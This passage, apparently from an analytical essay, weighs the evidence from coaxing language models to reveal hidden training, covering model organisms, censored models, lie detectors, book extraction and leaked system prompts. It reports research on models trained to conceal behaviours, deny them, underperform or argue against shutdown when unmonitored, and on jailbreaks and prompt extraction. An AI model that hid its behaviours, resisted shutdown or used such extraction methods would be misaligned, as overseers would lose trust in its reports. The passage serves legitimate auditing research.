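Besides injecting concepts, researchers can build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait, and then test ways of finding that trait. Because the researchers chose the trait, they can tell a real disclosure from an invented one, which someone reading a jailbreak transcript usually can't do.

These experiments provide the best evidence that pressure can make a model reveal something true.

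### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold," without ever saying it. Another follows a hidden instruction that comes encoded with each request, such as to write its reply as a telegram, but won't reveal the instruction. A third tailors its advice to a user it assumes is a woman, or in another version a man, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

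Only the encoded instruction, not the word or the gender, is in the model's context each time. No training example stated either one outright, so the models had to infer the word from hints that all fit "gold" and the gender from advice that suited only one gender. Before the main test, the researchers confirmed that the models used their secrets in relevant tasks.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and showed it the tested model's answer to a direct question and the output of one extraction method. It got one guess at the word, five at the instruction, and one at the gender.

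| Secret | Direct question only | With the most effective method |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Hidden instruction | 13.4% | 96.8% |
| User's gender | 50.5% | 97.7% |

The figures for the hidden instruction measure how close the auditor's best guess came to the real meaning. The others are the share of correct guesses, and random guessing would get 50 percent for gender. In all three cases, the most effective type of method had the model continue the user's side of the conversation instead of answering as the assistant. Methods that read the model's activations generally helped less, though one raised the auditor's accuracy on gender to 87 percent. The secret word was hard to extract because training had strongly suppressed the English word, and results improved when the researchers asked for it in another language.

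For the user's gender, pressure turned worthless evidence into strong evidence. If the auditor was equally accurate with both kinds of model, it was about 40 times as likely to guess "woman" for a model that had learned to assume a woman as for one that had learned to assume a man. But every model in this test had learned one or the other, and the auditor knew that. A model that assumes nothing about its users might also name a gender if made to complete a conversation that called for one.

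Cywiński and colleagues included an unmodified model, which had no secret, when they tested methods that read activations. The auditor guessed the secret word 42.1 percent of the time from a single ordinary hint. Readings from the trained models raised this rate to as much as 85.1 percent, while readings from the unmodified model lowered it to between 8.9 and 29.9 percent. The useful readings therefore contained information that came from the training. But the auditor only had to identify the secret, not how the model had acquired it.

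### Censored models

A secret from one short round of fine-tuning may be easier to extract than one that a company's full post-training has suppressed. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. When users ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse to answer or state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the information.

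The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such topics and selected 90, favoring those that Qwen3-32B had answered least accurately. They took the correct answers from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, which answered each question 20 times. They kept only the facts that came up at least three times and passed a check by another model, which left more than 1,500 reference facts. Each censored model then answered every question ten times, and the researchers counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it.

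By default, the smaller model in the study, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed about 26 percent of the facts. It revealed 73 percent after honesty training, which consisted of fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant truthfully says whether its previous reply was honest. None of these conversations concerned the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts before this training.

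In much larger models, methods that changed only the input text raised the share of facts revealed from 26 to 92 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and from about 40 to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling Qwen3's context with answers to random, unrelated questions also made its responses more accurate, as did fine-tuning it on ordinary chat data.

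No method removed all the falsehoods. After honesty training, the smaller Qwen3 model still contradicted 20.2 percent of the facts, down from 43.8 percent. The best result for any censored model was 2 percent. These figures pool ten answers to each question, but a person who publishes a screenshot has only one answer. After the training, 37 percent of the smaller model's individual answers contradicted at least one fact, down from 45 percent.

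A method that works on one model can also fail on another. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation was very effective for Cywiński and colleagues, but it reduced the share of facts that Qwen3-32B revealed from 69 to 54 percent. Instructing the smaller model to be accurate and unbiased barely changed the facts it revealed and doubled its refusals.

Still, this is a realistic case in which a developer trained models to withhold the truth and pressuring them recovered much of it. However, pretraining text usually contains no account of the model's own training run, though it contains many of the Tiananmen Square protests.

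### Asking a model whether it was wrong

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the two Qwen3 models, right after an answer, whether they had just made any inaccurate or biased statements. In a second version of the test, they attributed the same answer to a different model. They repeated both versions after honesty training, using the models' answers from before the training. The table shows how often the models said something was wrong with an answer.

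| Model and test | After untruthful answers | After truthful answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, own answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, own answer, after honesty training | 77.3% | 55.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, "another model's" answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, own answer | 20.5% | 51.6% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, own answer, after honesty training | 76.1% | 50.0% | 1.5 |
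| Qwen3-VL-8B, "another model's" answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 3.3 |

Both rates in each row come from the same model and the same question, so dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio. A confession from Qwen3-32B was moderate evidence that its answer had been untruthful. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its confession was, if anything, a reason to believe the original answer. Its 51.6 percent confession rate after truthful answers has a standard error of almost 9 points, probably because it gave so few truthful answers, but the gap between its two rates is much larger than that.

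Both models did better when the answer they were judging was presented as another model's. So they could often recognize the falsehoods, and the smaller model failed mainly when the falsehood was its own. An investigator who wants a model to assess a doubtful statement should therefore present it as someone else's.

The training that elicited many true facts from the smaller model made the larger model's confessions less useful. Qwen3-32B still confessed after about 77 percent of its untruthful answers, but it also confessed after more than half of its truthful ones, about twice as often as before. A test limited to untruthful answers would have missed this change. Russano and colleagues found a similar problem with students, whose false confessions rose much faster than their true ones when the experimenter applied pressure.

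### Learning from documents or from examples

Censored facts are about the outside world, but people who question a model about its training want to know about the model itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for that kind of test from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety, steering users toward emotional attachment or subtly favoring Russia's interests. All of them play PRISM-4, an invented assistant from the invented company Nexus Research.

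Half of the models learned their behavior from demonstrations, training on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about evaluations in which researchers had supposedly observed the behavior in PRISM-4. Both methods produced the intended behavior. Every model then received training not to confess, half by a milder method and half by a stronger one.

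Before the training against confession, all the models that had learned from documents confessed frequently, while most of those that had learned from demonstrations didn't confess reliably. That training made confessions rarer in both groups, but the models that had learned from documents still confessed more readily.

The documents state thousands of times that PRISM-4 behaves in a certain way, so a model trained on them can repeat the claim. A model trained on demonstrations has to describe its own tendency without having seen a description of it. If the example answers and ratings used in post-training instill a habit that nobody intended, no document describes that habit either, so a model is poorly placed to report it. These are probably the habits outsiders would most like to know about.

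A model that learned its confession from documents can also repeat false claims from them. The documents used by Sheshadri and colleagues describe evaluations that never took place. If someone asked one of these models how its behavior was discovered, it could describe the fictional researchers and tests in detail. An investigator who tested the model and confirmed the behavior might then believe the rest of its account.

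Sheshadri and colleagues also had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each of the 56 models and make ten guesses at its behavior. It found the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent overall, and to nearly 87 percent for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. But for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved the result by more than about 2 percentage points.

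Some of the investigator's successes didn't depend on a confession. One model gives uncritical praise to researchers from Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. When it had to write messages from imaginary users, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator therefore compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 14 of 16 attempts. The imaginary users were useful because they reflected the training conversations, whether or not the model could have described its own bias.

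### False confessions

One AuditBench tool pushed the models' activations in a direction associated with honesty. The models then often falsely confessed to misconduct. The investigator spent time on these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

Some models confess falsely even without this kind of intervention. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked unmodified models 40 questions about each of four AuditBench behaviors. Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about each behavior, though it had not been trained to have any of them. Two newer Qwen models confessed on 0 to 2.5 percent. On a separate set of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming on tests, Llama 3.3 70B gave three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six. Three other models, one from Google and two from OpenAI, gave none.

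Dividing AuditBench's rate of true confessions by one of these rates of false ones wouldn't give a valid likelihood ratio, because the studies elicited confessions differently. If a model with a hidden behavior confessed 60 percent of the time, dividing by Llama's 20 percent would give 3, and dividing by Qwen's 2.5 percent would give 24. But Cooney and colleagues named the behavior in their questions, so a model only had to say yes. Sheshadri and colleagues used prompts that didn't mention the behavior and counted a confession only if the model described it. An unmodified Llama might almost never confess under those conditions, or it might confess more often than expected. Qwen's rate is even less relevant, because it comes from a different model.

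A valid ratio requires asking the same questions of two models that are as similar as possible, except that only one has the trait. Russano and colleagues kept the questioning the same by having the experimenter read one script to both guilty and innocent students.

In one small comparison of this kind, Cooney and colleagues asked 22 yes-or-no questions of plain Llama 3.3 70B and a version with a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. For the version with the hidden objective, the correct answer to 11 of the questions was yes. It said yes to three of those 11, and plain Llama said yes to four. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a yes was evidence of anything.

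The individual answers aren't reassuring either. Both models said they had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one. The version with the real objective also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. When asked in two different ways whether it had been trained to exploit reward models, it said no both times.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They trained five small Qwen models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews the answers. For example, one stops partway through long tasks, and another argues against being shut down. They also trained five matching control models that behave well whatever the system prompt says. The researchers put each pair under ten kinds of pressure and collected 100 responses to each. They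 counted an output as a leak if it admitted the behavior, described it recognizably or gave a plausible cause for it. The models trained to misbehave and the controls leaked at indistinguishable rates, so the likelihood ratio of a leak was close to 1.

The way the researchers pressed the models helps explain this result. They generally assumed the behavior was present and invited the model to explain it, which a control model could do just as fluently by saying, for instance, that its training had taught it to please people. Many published extractions consist of this sort of explanation. The test may have missed a small difference, because the researchers also counted admissions about AI assistants in general. The models that had the behavior may also have had trouble reporting it because it depended on a trigger.

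The weights still contained evidence of the hidden behavior that the models' statements didn't reveal. When Kane and colleagues fine-tuned a small fraction of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the behavior, the guilty model learned it faster than its control did. To use this method, an investigator must be able to fine-tune the model and must already suspect a particular behavior.

### Checking the answer key

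All of these experiments depend on the models having the secrets that researchers tried to give them, which is hard to establish. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned a reflex that involves no belief. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. The developers of several, including AuditBench, had checked how the models behave but not whether the models have any beliefs about that behavior. If a model doesn't know that it has a trait, its denial isn't a lie, and an extraction method that finds nothing hasn't necessarily failed.

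Cooney and colleagues consider the gender models from Cywiński and colleagues the best supported of the open models they reviewed. But when they gave new kinds of tasks to the version meant to assume the user is a woman, it still assumed a man 23 percent of the time.

Some AuditBench models don't even reliably show their documented behavior. Before using AuditBench models in their own study, Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They decided in advance that a model would pass only if it showed its documented behavior in more than half of the situations designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than plain Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. Those that failed included the models that were supposed to flatter users, promote themselves and favor Russia.

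This doesn't discredit the main AuditBench results, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of their Llama-based models showed their behavior more strongly than plain Llama did. But a model could meet that standard while showing the behavior only weakly. If a model barely favors Russia in practice but says that it favors Russia, the benchmark would count the confession as correct, even though it would mislead someone using it to predict the model's behavior.

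To get firmer ground truth, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a user asks one of them about gender, it reasons that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it. The researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested the gender models on new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb can take a feminine ending. The models applied the belief in 60 percent of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78 percent when built on Qwen 3.6. A model can often answer well without using the belief, so neither rate needs to reach 100 percent.

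Cooney and colleagues then tested four lie detectors on these models. Three of the detectors use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. When a prompt had told the models to lie, the median accuracy of these three was between 81 and 85 percent, where guessing would get 50. When the lying came from training, it fell to between 50 and 65 percent. The fourth detector, another AI model that read the written reasoning, still reached 82 percent, but the researchers had helped it by selecting examples whose reasoning revealed the lie. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A reader who has only a screenshot has even less evidence, because it doesn't include the activations and usually doesn't include the reasoning.

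## Recited system prompts and training documents

A recited text can be good evidence of what a model has received, even when nobody can tell what the model believes and regardless of what it outputs about its training. A model could hardly output three pages of a novel unless it had received them from somewhere.

To judge a recital, an investigator needs an independent original to compare it with, one that existed before anyone questioned the model and was not written from the model's output. If the two match, the investigator then has to ask how easily the match could have arisen another way.

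### How long a match has to be

Suppose a model has never encountered a certain passage, but at each point it has a 30 percent chance of guessing the next token from the ones before it. The chance that it gets 50 tokens in a row right, or about 38 words, is

0.3⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁷

which is roughly one in 10²⁶. Even 100,000 attempts would raise the chance only to about one in 10²¹.

Models memorize only part of their training text, but this barely weakens the evidence from a recital. If a model that had trained on the passage recited it once in a thousand attempts, the likelihood ratio of a recital would still be above 10²³. A single failure to recite the passage would be almost no evidence that the model hadn't trained on it, because a model that had would fail 99.9 percent of the time.

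Predictable text is easier to match by chance. In a standard legal notice or a well-known proverb, the model might have a 90 percent chance of guessing each token. It would then get 50 in a row right about once in 200 attempts, and a match would need to be about 570 tokens long to be as improbable as the first one.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give a rough upper limit for the risk of a false match. It is the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs, assuming those outputs are about equally likely. If a prompt counts from one to four, only one continuation is likely, so continuing the count is no evidence about the model's training. The same is true if the prompt asks the model to repeat a string of random characters. But the opening of a news article could continue in countless ways. Plausible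 outputs are hard to count in real cases, so researchers follow rules of thumb that the recited text should be long and unpredictable, and the prompt short. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier studies that followed these rules reported no false positives.

Once chance is ruled out, the remaining question is how the words reached the model. A complete log shows whether the questioner pasted them in or the model found them in a web search. The model may also have learned the passage from a review or fan site that quoted it, which is harder to rule out. A longer recital makes this less likely, because many websites quote a famous paragraph but few reproduce a whole chapter. No recital can identify the particular copy, though, since a purchased e-book and a pirated one contain the same words.

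### Why a model's confidence is not enough

When a model does not recite a text, some researchers use membership inference instead. They measure the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of the text. If the probabilities are unusually high, they infer that the text was in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this test can't prove a commercial model was trained on an ordinary text, because nobody can establish how often the test gives a false positive. Measuring that directly would require retraining the same model without the text and checking whether it was still as confident. Outsiders have neither the data nor the exact training procedure, and retraining a large model would cost too much even if they did.

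As a substitute, some researchers test the model on articles published after its training data ends, which it can't have learned from. But newer articles mention new events and people, so the model might predict older articles better even if it had trained on none of them. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem but limits the test to a narrow window of time. The developer may also have collected that newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested articles would be in the training data.

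Another proposal is to compare a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that includes both Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A developer later removes every excerpt of her books from its training data. A model trained on the remaining data would still predict a page about Harry Potter better than the same page with the name Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles, news reports and fan sites. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and models learn from that writing too. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarize a book is weak evidence that it trained on it, although some authors who sued OpenAI relied on such summaries.

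Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flagged data as training data when it only resembled something in the training set. They pointed out that an accused company could use this weakness to discredit an investigator in court.

Membership inference can work if the author plants a marker in the text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in each article. Nobody will quote the number, so publishing it doesn't affect what anyone else writes. If the model later ranks the real number among the ten most likely of the billion possibilities, the chance of a false positive is one in 100 million. But few texts contain such a marker. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues accept verbatim reproduction as proof if the text is long and unpredictable enough.

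Quotation also complicates evidence from reproduction, because a model that recites a famous line may have learned it from any of thousands of web pages that quote it. The line was still in the training data, though, whereas a model that is merely confident about a text may never have been trained on it.

### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would recite copyrighted books. They supplied only a short passage from the opening of each book, so the model had to produce the rest. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

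| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking. The researchers chose books that an open model was known to have memorized heavily, but most of their attempts on books still in copyright recovered no more than 10 percent of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recited almost all of four books, two of them in copyright.

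The researchers counted matches conservatively. They allowed small gaps, but a passage had to contain at least 100 matching words in the right order, whereas earlier studies had required about 38. In one example, Gemini's version of a passage from *The Da Vinci Code* shared several phrases with the original, but each was too short to count.

Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they inferred from the models' recitations that it contained the recited text. The inference is reasonable, especially since they knew that the books were in collections that developers commonly use for pretraining. They limit their claim to the passages a model recited, except for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely, where they extend it to the whole book.

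The jailbreaks do little to weaken this evidence, since neither pressure nor 5,179 attempts could make a model reproduce the text of a novel it had not memorized. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is a poor measure of how much of the book it had memorized, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter.

### Lyrics and news articles in court

Courts have begun to consider this kind of evidence. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), Munich's regional court (LG München I) ruled against OpenAI in a suit over the lyrics of nine German songs, brought by GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics by title, without web search, and received recognizable but altered versions.

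OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these outputs, and demonstrated how a user might do so by giving ChatGPT a riddle of 13 questions with one-word answers. The questions included six times six, the abbreviation of the Bank for International Settlements, and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Strung together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The riddle contaminated the output by determining every word, so a model that had never encountered either song could have solved it.

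The judges accepted that users can provoke outputs in this way, but found that GEMA's simple questions were nothing like the riddle. A song's title may reveal a few words of the chorus, but not the verses. The judges also ruled out chance because the lyrics were so long and complex.

Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, writes that the comparison convinced the court even without knowledge of the specific training data. But the judges didn't have to infer that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, because, as they expressly noted, nobody disputed it. For cases where the training data are unknown, they mentioned measures of how confidently a model produces its output, which resemble the measures that Zhang and colleagues consider inadequate as proof of training. The case is a useful check on recitals because these matched texts that OpenAI had used, but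 it doesn't show how a court would treat a recital if the developer denied the training.

*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a summary of the case, lists OpenAI's appeal as pending. The same court has since ruled against the music generator Suno, again on the ground that users could get the original works out of the model. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

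OpenAI has raised similar objections in the United States. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called such outputs a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and picked its examples from many attempts. In a court filing the next month, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). OpenAI also said that the Times had fed in parts of the articles it wanted, and that nearly all of those articles were already on several public websites, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported the Times's reply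 that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough.

Tens of thousands of attempts could produce a one-word match by chance, but they can't explain a long one. Deceptive prompts can't explain a long match either, unless they contain the text. If the Times did supply part of an article, only the text the model added should count. The objection about other websites is stronger, because the model may have learned an article from a copy. That would weaken a claim that OpenAI took the article from the Times's own site, but not the claim that the article's text was in the training data.

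In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This rate is evidence of how often users receive copied articles, but a model can store a text that hardly anyone asks for. In the same filing, OpenAI defended pretraining on articles as "transformative," a term in US copyright law for a use that gives a work a new purpose or meaning. The parties now seem to dispute whether the training was lawful more than whether it happened. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

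### The Claude Opus 4.5 document

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss extracted a long document from Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone can compare a recited novel with a printed copy, but nobody outside Anthropic had an original of this document to compare it with.

Willison (2025) quotes Weiss's account in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*. Weiss was trying to extract the model's system prompt on the day Anthropic released it when a section labeled "soul_overview" appeared. Claude models often invented sections at the beginning of their prompts in his experience, so he first considered that this one might be made up too. But the label seemed oddly specific. He regenerated the answer ten times, and the only difference was one missing remark in parentheses. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, he then had several copies of the model reconstruct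 the whole text together. The result was about 14,000 tokens long.

Ten samples from one model aren't independent, but they can help distinguish stored text from improvisation. Suppose the most likely token had a probability of 90 percent at every step. If the software drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, it would choose the most likely one 200 times in a row only about once in a billion attempts. A long text that keeps coming out the same must therefore have token probabilities very close to 100 percent almost throughout, as memorized text does. This reasoning fails if the software always picks the most likely token, because then invented text will also repeat exactly.

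The repetitions couldn't show who wrote the text or what Anthropic had used it for. Willison saw the text but decided not to write about it while it was unconfirmed. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, later confirmed that it was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on that document. The training included supervised learning, which is training on example texts. She said the extractions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document."

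Askell also explained that the odd label came from inside Anthropic, where people had come to call the text the "soul doc." Claude had evidently picked up the nickname, though the company planned to call the text something else. An outsider would have been unlikely to guess the nickname, so the label was also a trace of training.

Yet the output gave the wrong source for the text. Weiss had asked for the system prompt, and the model presented the document as part of it, but the document was stored in the weights. Someone who took the answer as testimony would have believed something false about Claude's instructions, even though the same answer, treated as a trace, led to a real training document.

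In January 2026, Anthropic published a full version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), whose opening closely resembles that of the extracted text. Both call Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet" and explain the bet in the same 32 words, including a cross-reference to the company's core views. Those words are about 42 tokens, and if each token had a 30 percent chance of matching, the chance of matching them all would be about one in 10²². The published version isn't strictly independent of the leak, because it came out afterward. But Anthropic had no obvious reason to copy its own constitution from a leak, and Askell had already confirmed that a source document existed. The match alone also can't rule out that the model learned the sentence from something Anthropic had published earlier.

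### The disputed passages

Elsewhere the two texts differ, and people disagree about why. According to The Decoder, the extracted document allows operators to adjust how Claude handles explicit content. Some critics say its first example of something an operator could allow was erotic content. They point out that the published constitution contains no such example and that Anthropic's terms of service prohibited such content. They conclude that the passage is a false memory.

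The critics' explanation is that reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers, could have altered the model's memory of the document along with its behavior. Whenever the model drew on that memory to write an answer, training adjusted the weights toward whatever scored better.

They have similar doubts about a line that calls Claude "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue." The constitution instead calls Claude central to the company's commercial success. A model that had read many stories about greedy AI companies might have added the emphasis on revenue, but the company might equally have toned down an internal document before publishing it.

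The main reply to the critics is that the published text is a later version. Askell said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, and the constitution, at over 35,000 tokens, is about two and a half times as long as the extraction. Anthropic employees who shared the new text online wrote that it contained "almost all" of the earlier content, so some passages may have been cut. We should therefore expect differences even if the model remembered correctly, and a passage's absence from the constitution is only weak evidence of an error.

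The argument from the terms of service is stronger because it doesn't depend on the later version, but it isn't decisive, since a company's internal guidance doesn't always match its public rules. Critics also report that Opus 4.5 would write erotic material if its instructions allowed it. That fits the extracted passage, but the model would behave the same way if it had learned the rule from example conversations or was acting on a false memory.

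Some errors seem likely. Askell said the extractions weren't perfect, and readers noticed that the text repeats some segments before moving on, which a finished document probably wouldn't do. But an error in one passage doesn't show that any other passage is wrong.

To settle the matter, Anthropic would have to release the versions of the document it used to train Opus 4.5 and the training texts derived from them. The derived texts are needed because Claude uses the constitution to write synthetic training data, including material meant to help it learn the constitution. If the passage on erotic content were in the original document, the recital would be accurate. If it appeared only in the synthetic material, the model would have reproduced a real training text but attributed it to the wrong document. If it appeared in neither, the critics would be right that it was an error. Even then,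 Anthropic would need to repeat the extraction on versions of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether that stage had caused the error.

### Reading a prompt and recalling a document

An extracted system prompt should be more accurate than an extracted training document, because a model can copy its prompt but has to recall the document. But a request for the prompt can also produce text from elsewhere, as the Opus 4.5 case shows. According to Weiss, Claude models since Claude 4 had added invented sections when reciting their prompts, and Opus 4.5 added a real document from its training.

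The document's length was one clue that it wasn't in the system prompt. Willison noted that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the system prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.5, so that prompt must be under about 3,500 tokens, too short to contain a 14,000-token document.

People with access to the model outside the operator's app can run a more direct test by questioning it without the system prompt. Any long text it still produces that the questioner didn't supply must come from the weights or from a search. If the operator changes its prompt and the recited text changes the same day, the text almost certainly came from the prompt.

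When an operator publishes its prompts, as Anthropic and xAI have done, anyone can compare them with a leaked version. The comparison should measure both omissions and additions, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they compared a model's output with each book. Additions matter more for a leaked prompt, because an invented line may be the most scandalous one and the one people quote. If a quoted line is missing from the published version, the model may have invented it, but the operator may also have been using a different version that day, so the comparison has to use the prompt for the same product and date.

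An exact match can also mislead. Once an operator publishes a prompt, other websites may copy it, and later models may learn it from those copies. Such a model could recite the old prompt perfectly even if the operator had replaced it months before.

An accurate copy of the current system prompt shows what the operator told the model to do, but it is poor evidence of what the model learned in training. If the prompt tells the model to avoid some topic, the operator may have added that rule because training had failed to teach it.

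## Claims about which model or company a system comes from

Models sometimes give a competitor's name as their own, as Spark did when it introduced itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, became known for telling early users that it was ChatGPT. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports a similar case from July 2026. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was asked ten times who it was, with an empty system prompt, and answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times. Three days later it answered "Kimi" every time, and the paper says Moonshot had probably fixed the problem on its servers.

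American models also misidentify themselves. According to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese which model it is.

Many people take such answers as signs of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A model trained on Claude's conversations could easily have learned to introduce itself as Claude. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

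### Asking eight models who made them

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to turn this inference into a measurement. They questioned eight chat models about the team that built them, its partners, its industry, its technology and its location. A program wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, and a GPT model compared each answer with a correct statement of the tested model's identity. The program used answers that contradicted the statement to guide the next round of jailbreaks, so it was searching for prompts that produced contradictions.

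The loose score counted every contradiction, while the strict score counted only answers in which a model claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic. People who checked samples of the flagged answers agreed with 78 to 90 percent of the loose judgments and 96 to 100 percent of the strict ones.

Three Chinese models, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, gave the largest number of suspicious answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions.

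Two of their results suggest the scores measure something else. They point out that Microsoft's Phi-4 was explicitly designed to learn from GPT's outputs, yet it didn't get the highest score. It usually answered that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. They infer that its developers had curated the data about its identity.

The other result comes from comparing models before and after post-training. The base version of Qwen 2.5 72B had a strict score of 21 percent, and the post-trained version scored zero. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that base models are more distilled. But developers make the post-trained version by training the base version further, which can't remove anything from the model's training history. Post-training more likely taught the model its own name.

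The researchers also used a model to rate how closely each model's ordinary answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares this rating with the strict score for four of the models.

| Model | Claimed an OpenAI or Anthropic identity | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 25% | 4.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (post-trained) | 0% | 4.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 4.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (post-trained) | 8% | 3.63 |

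The two columns disagree more than they should if both measured distillation. Qwen 2.5 72B never claimed a false identity, yet it resembled GPT-4o slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 did. Llama sometimes claimed a false identity but resembled GPT-4o least.

The similarity ratings are ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, and its rating on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. So distillation can raise the rating, but a high rating may have other causes, since good solutions to a math problem tend to look alike.

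### Other ways to pick up the wrong name

The most obvious alternative explanation is ordinary web text, which now contains a great many chatbot conversations. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. If web text is the source, base models should already misidentify themselves, mostly as the assistant people write about most, and models with older training data should do so less often. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports this pattern in nine base models. All but Pythia, the oldest, mostly called themselves GPT, and Claude's share of the answers began to grow only in the later models.

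This explanation fits DeepSeek-V3's claim to be ChatGPT better than K3's claim to be Claude. None of the six other models tested alongside K3 gave another model's name when asked directly with an empty prompt. But their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to give their own names.

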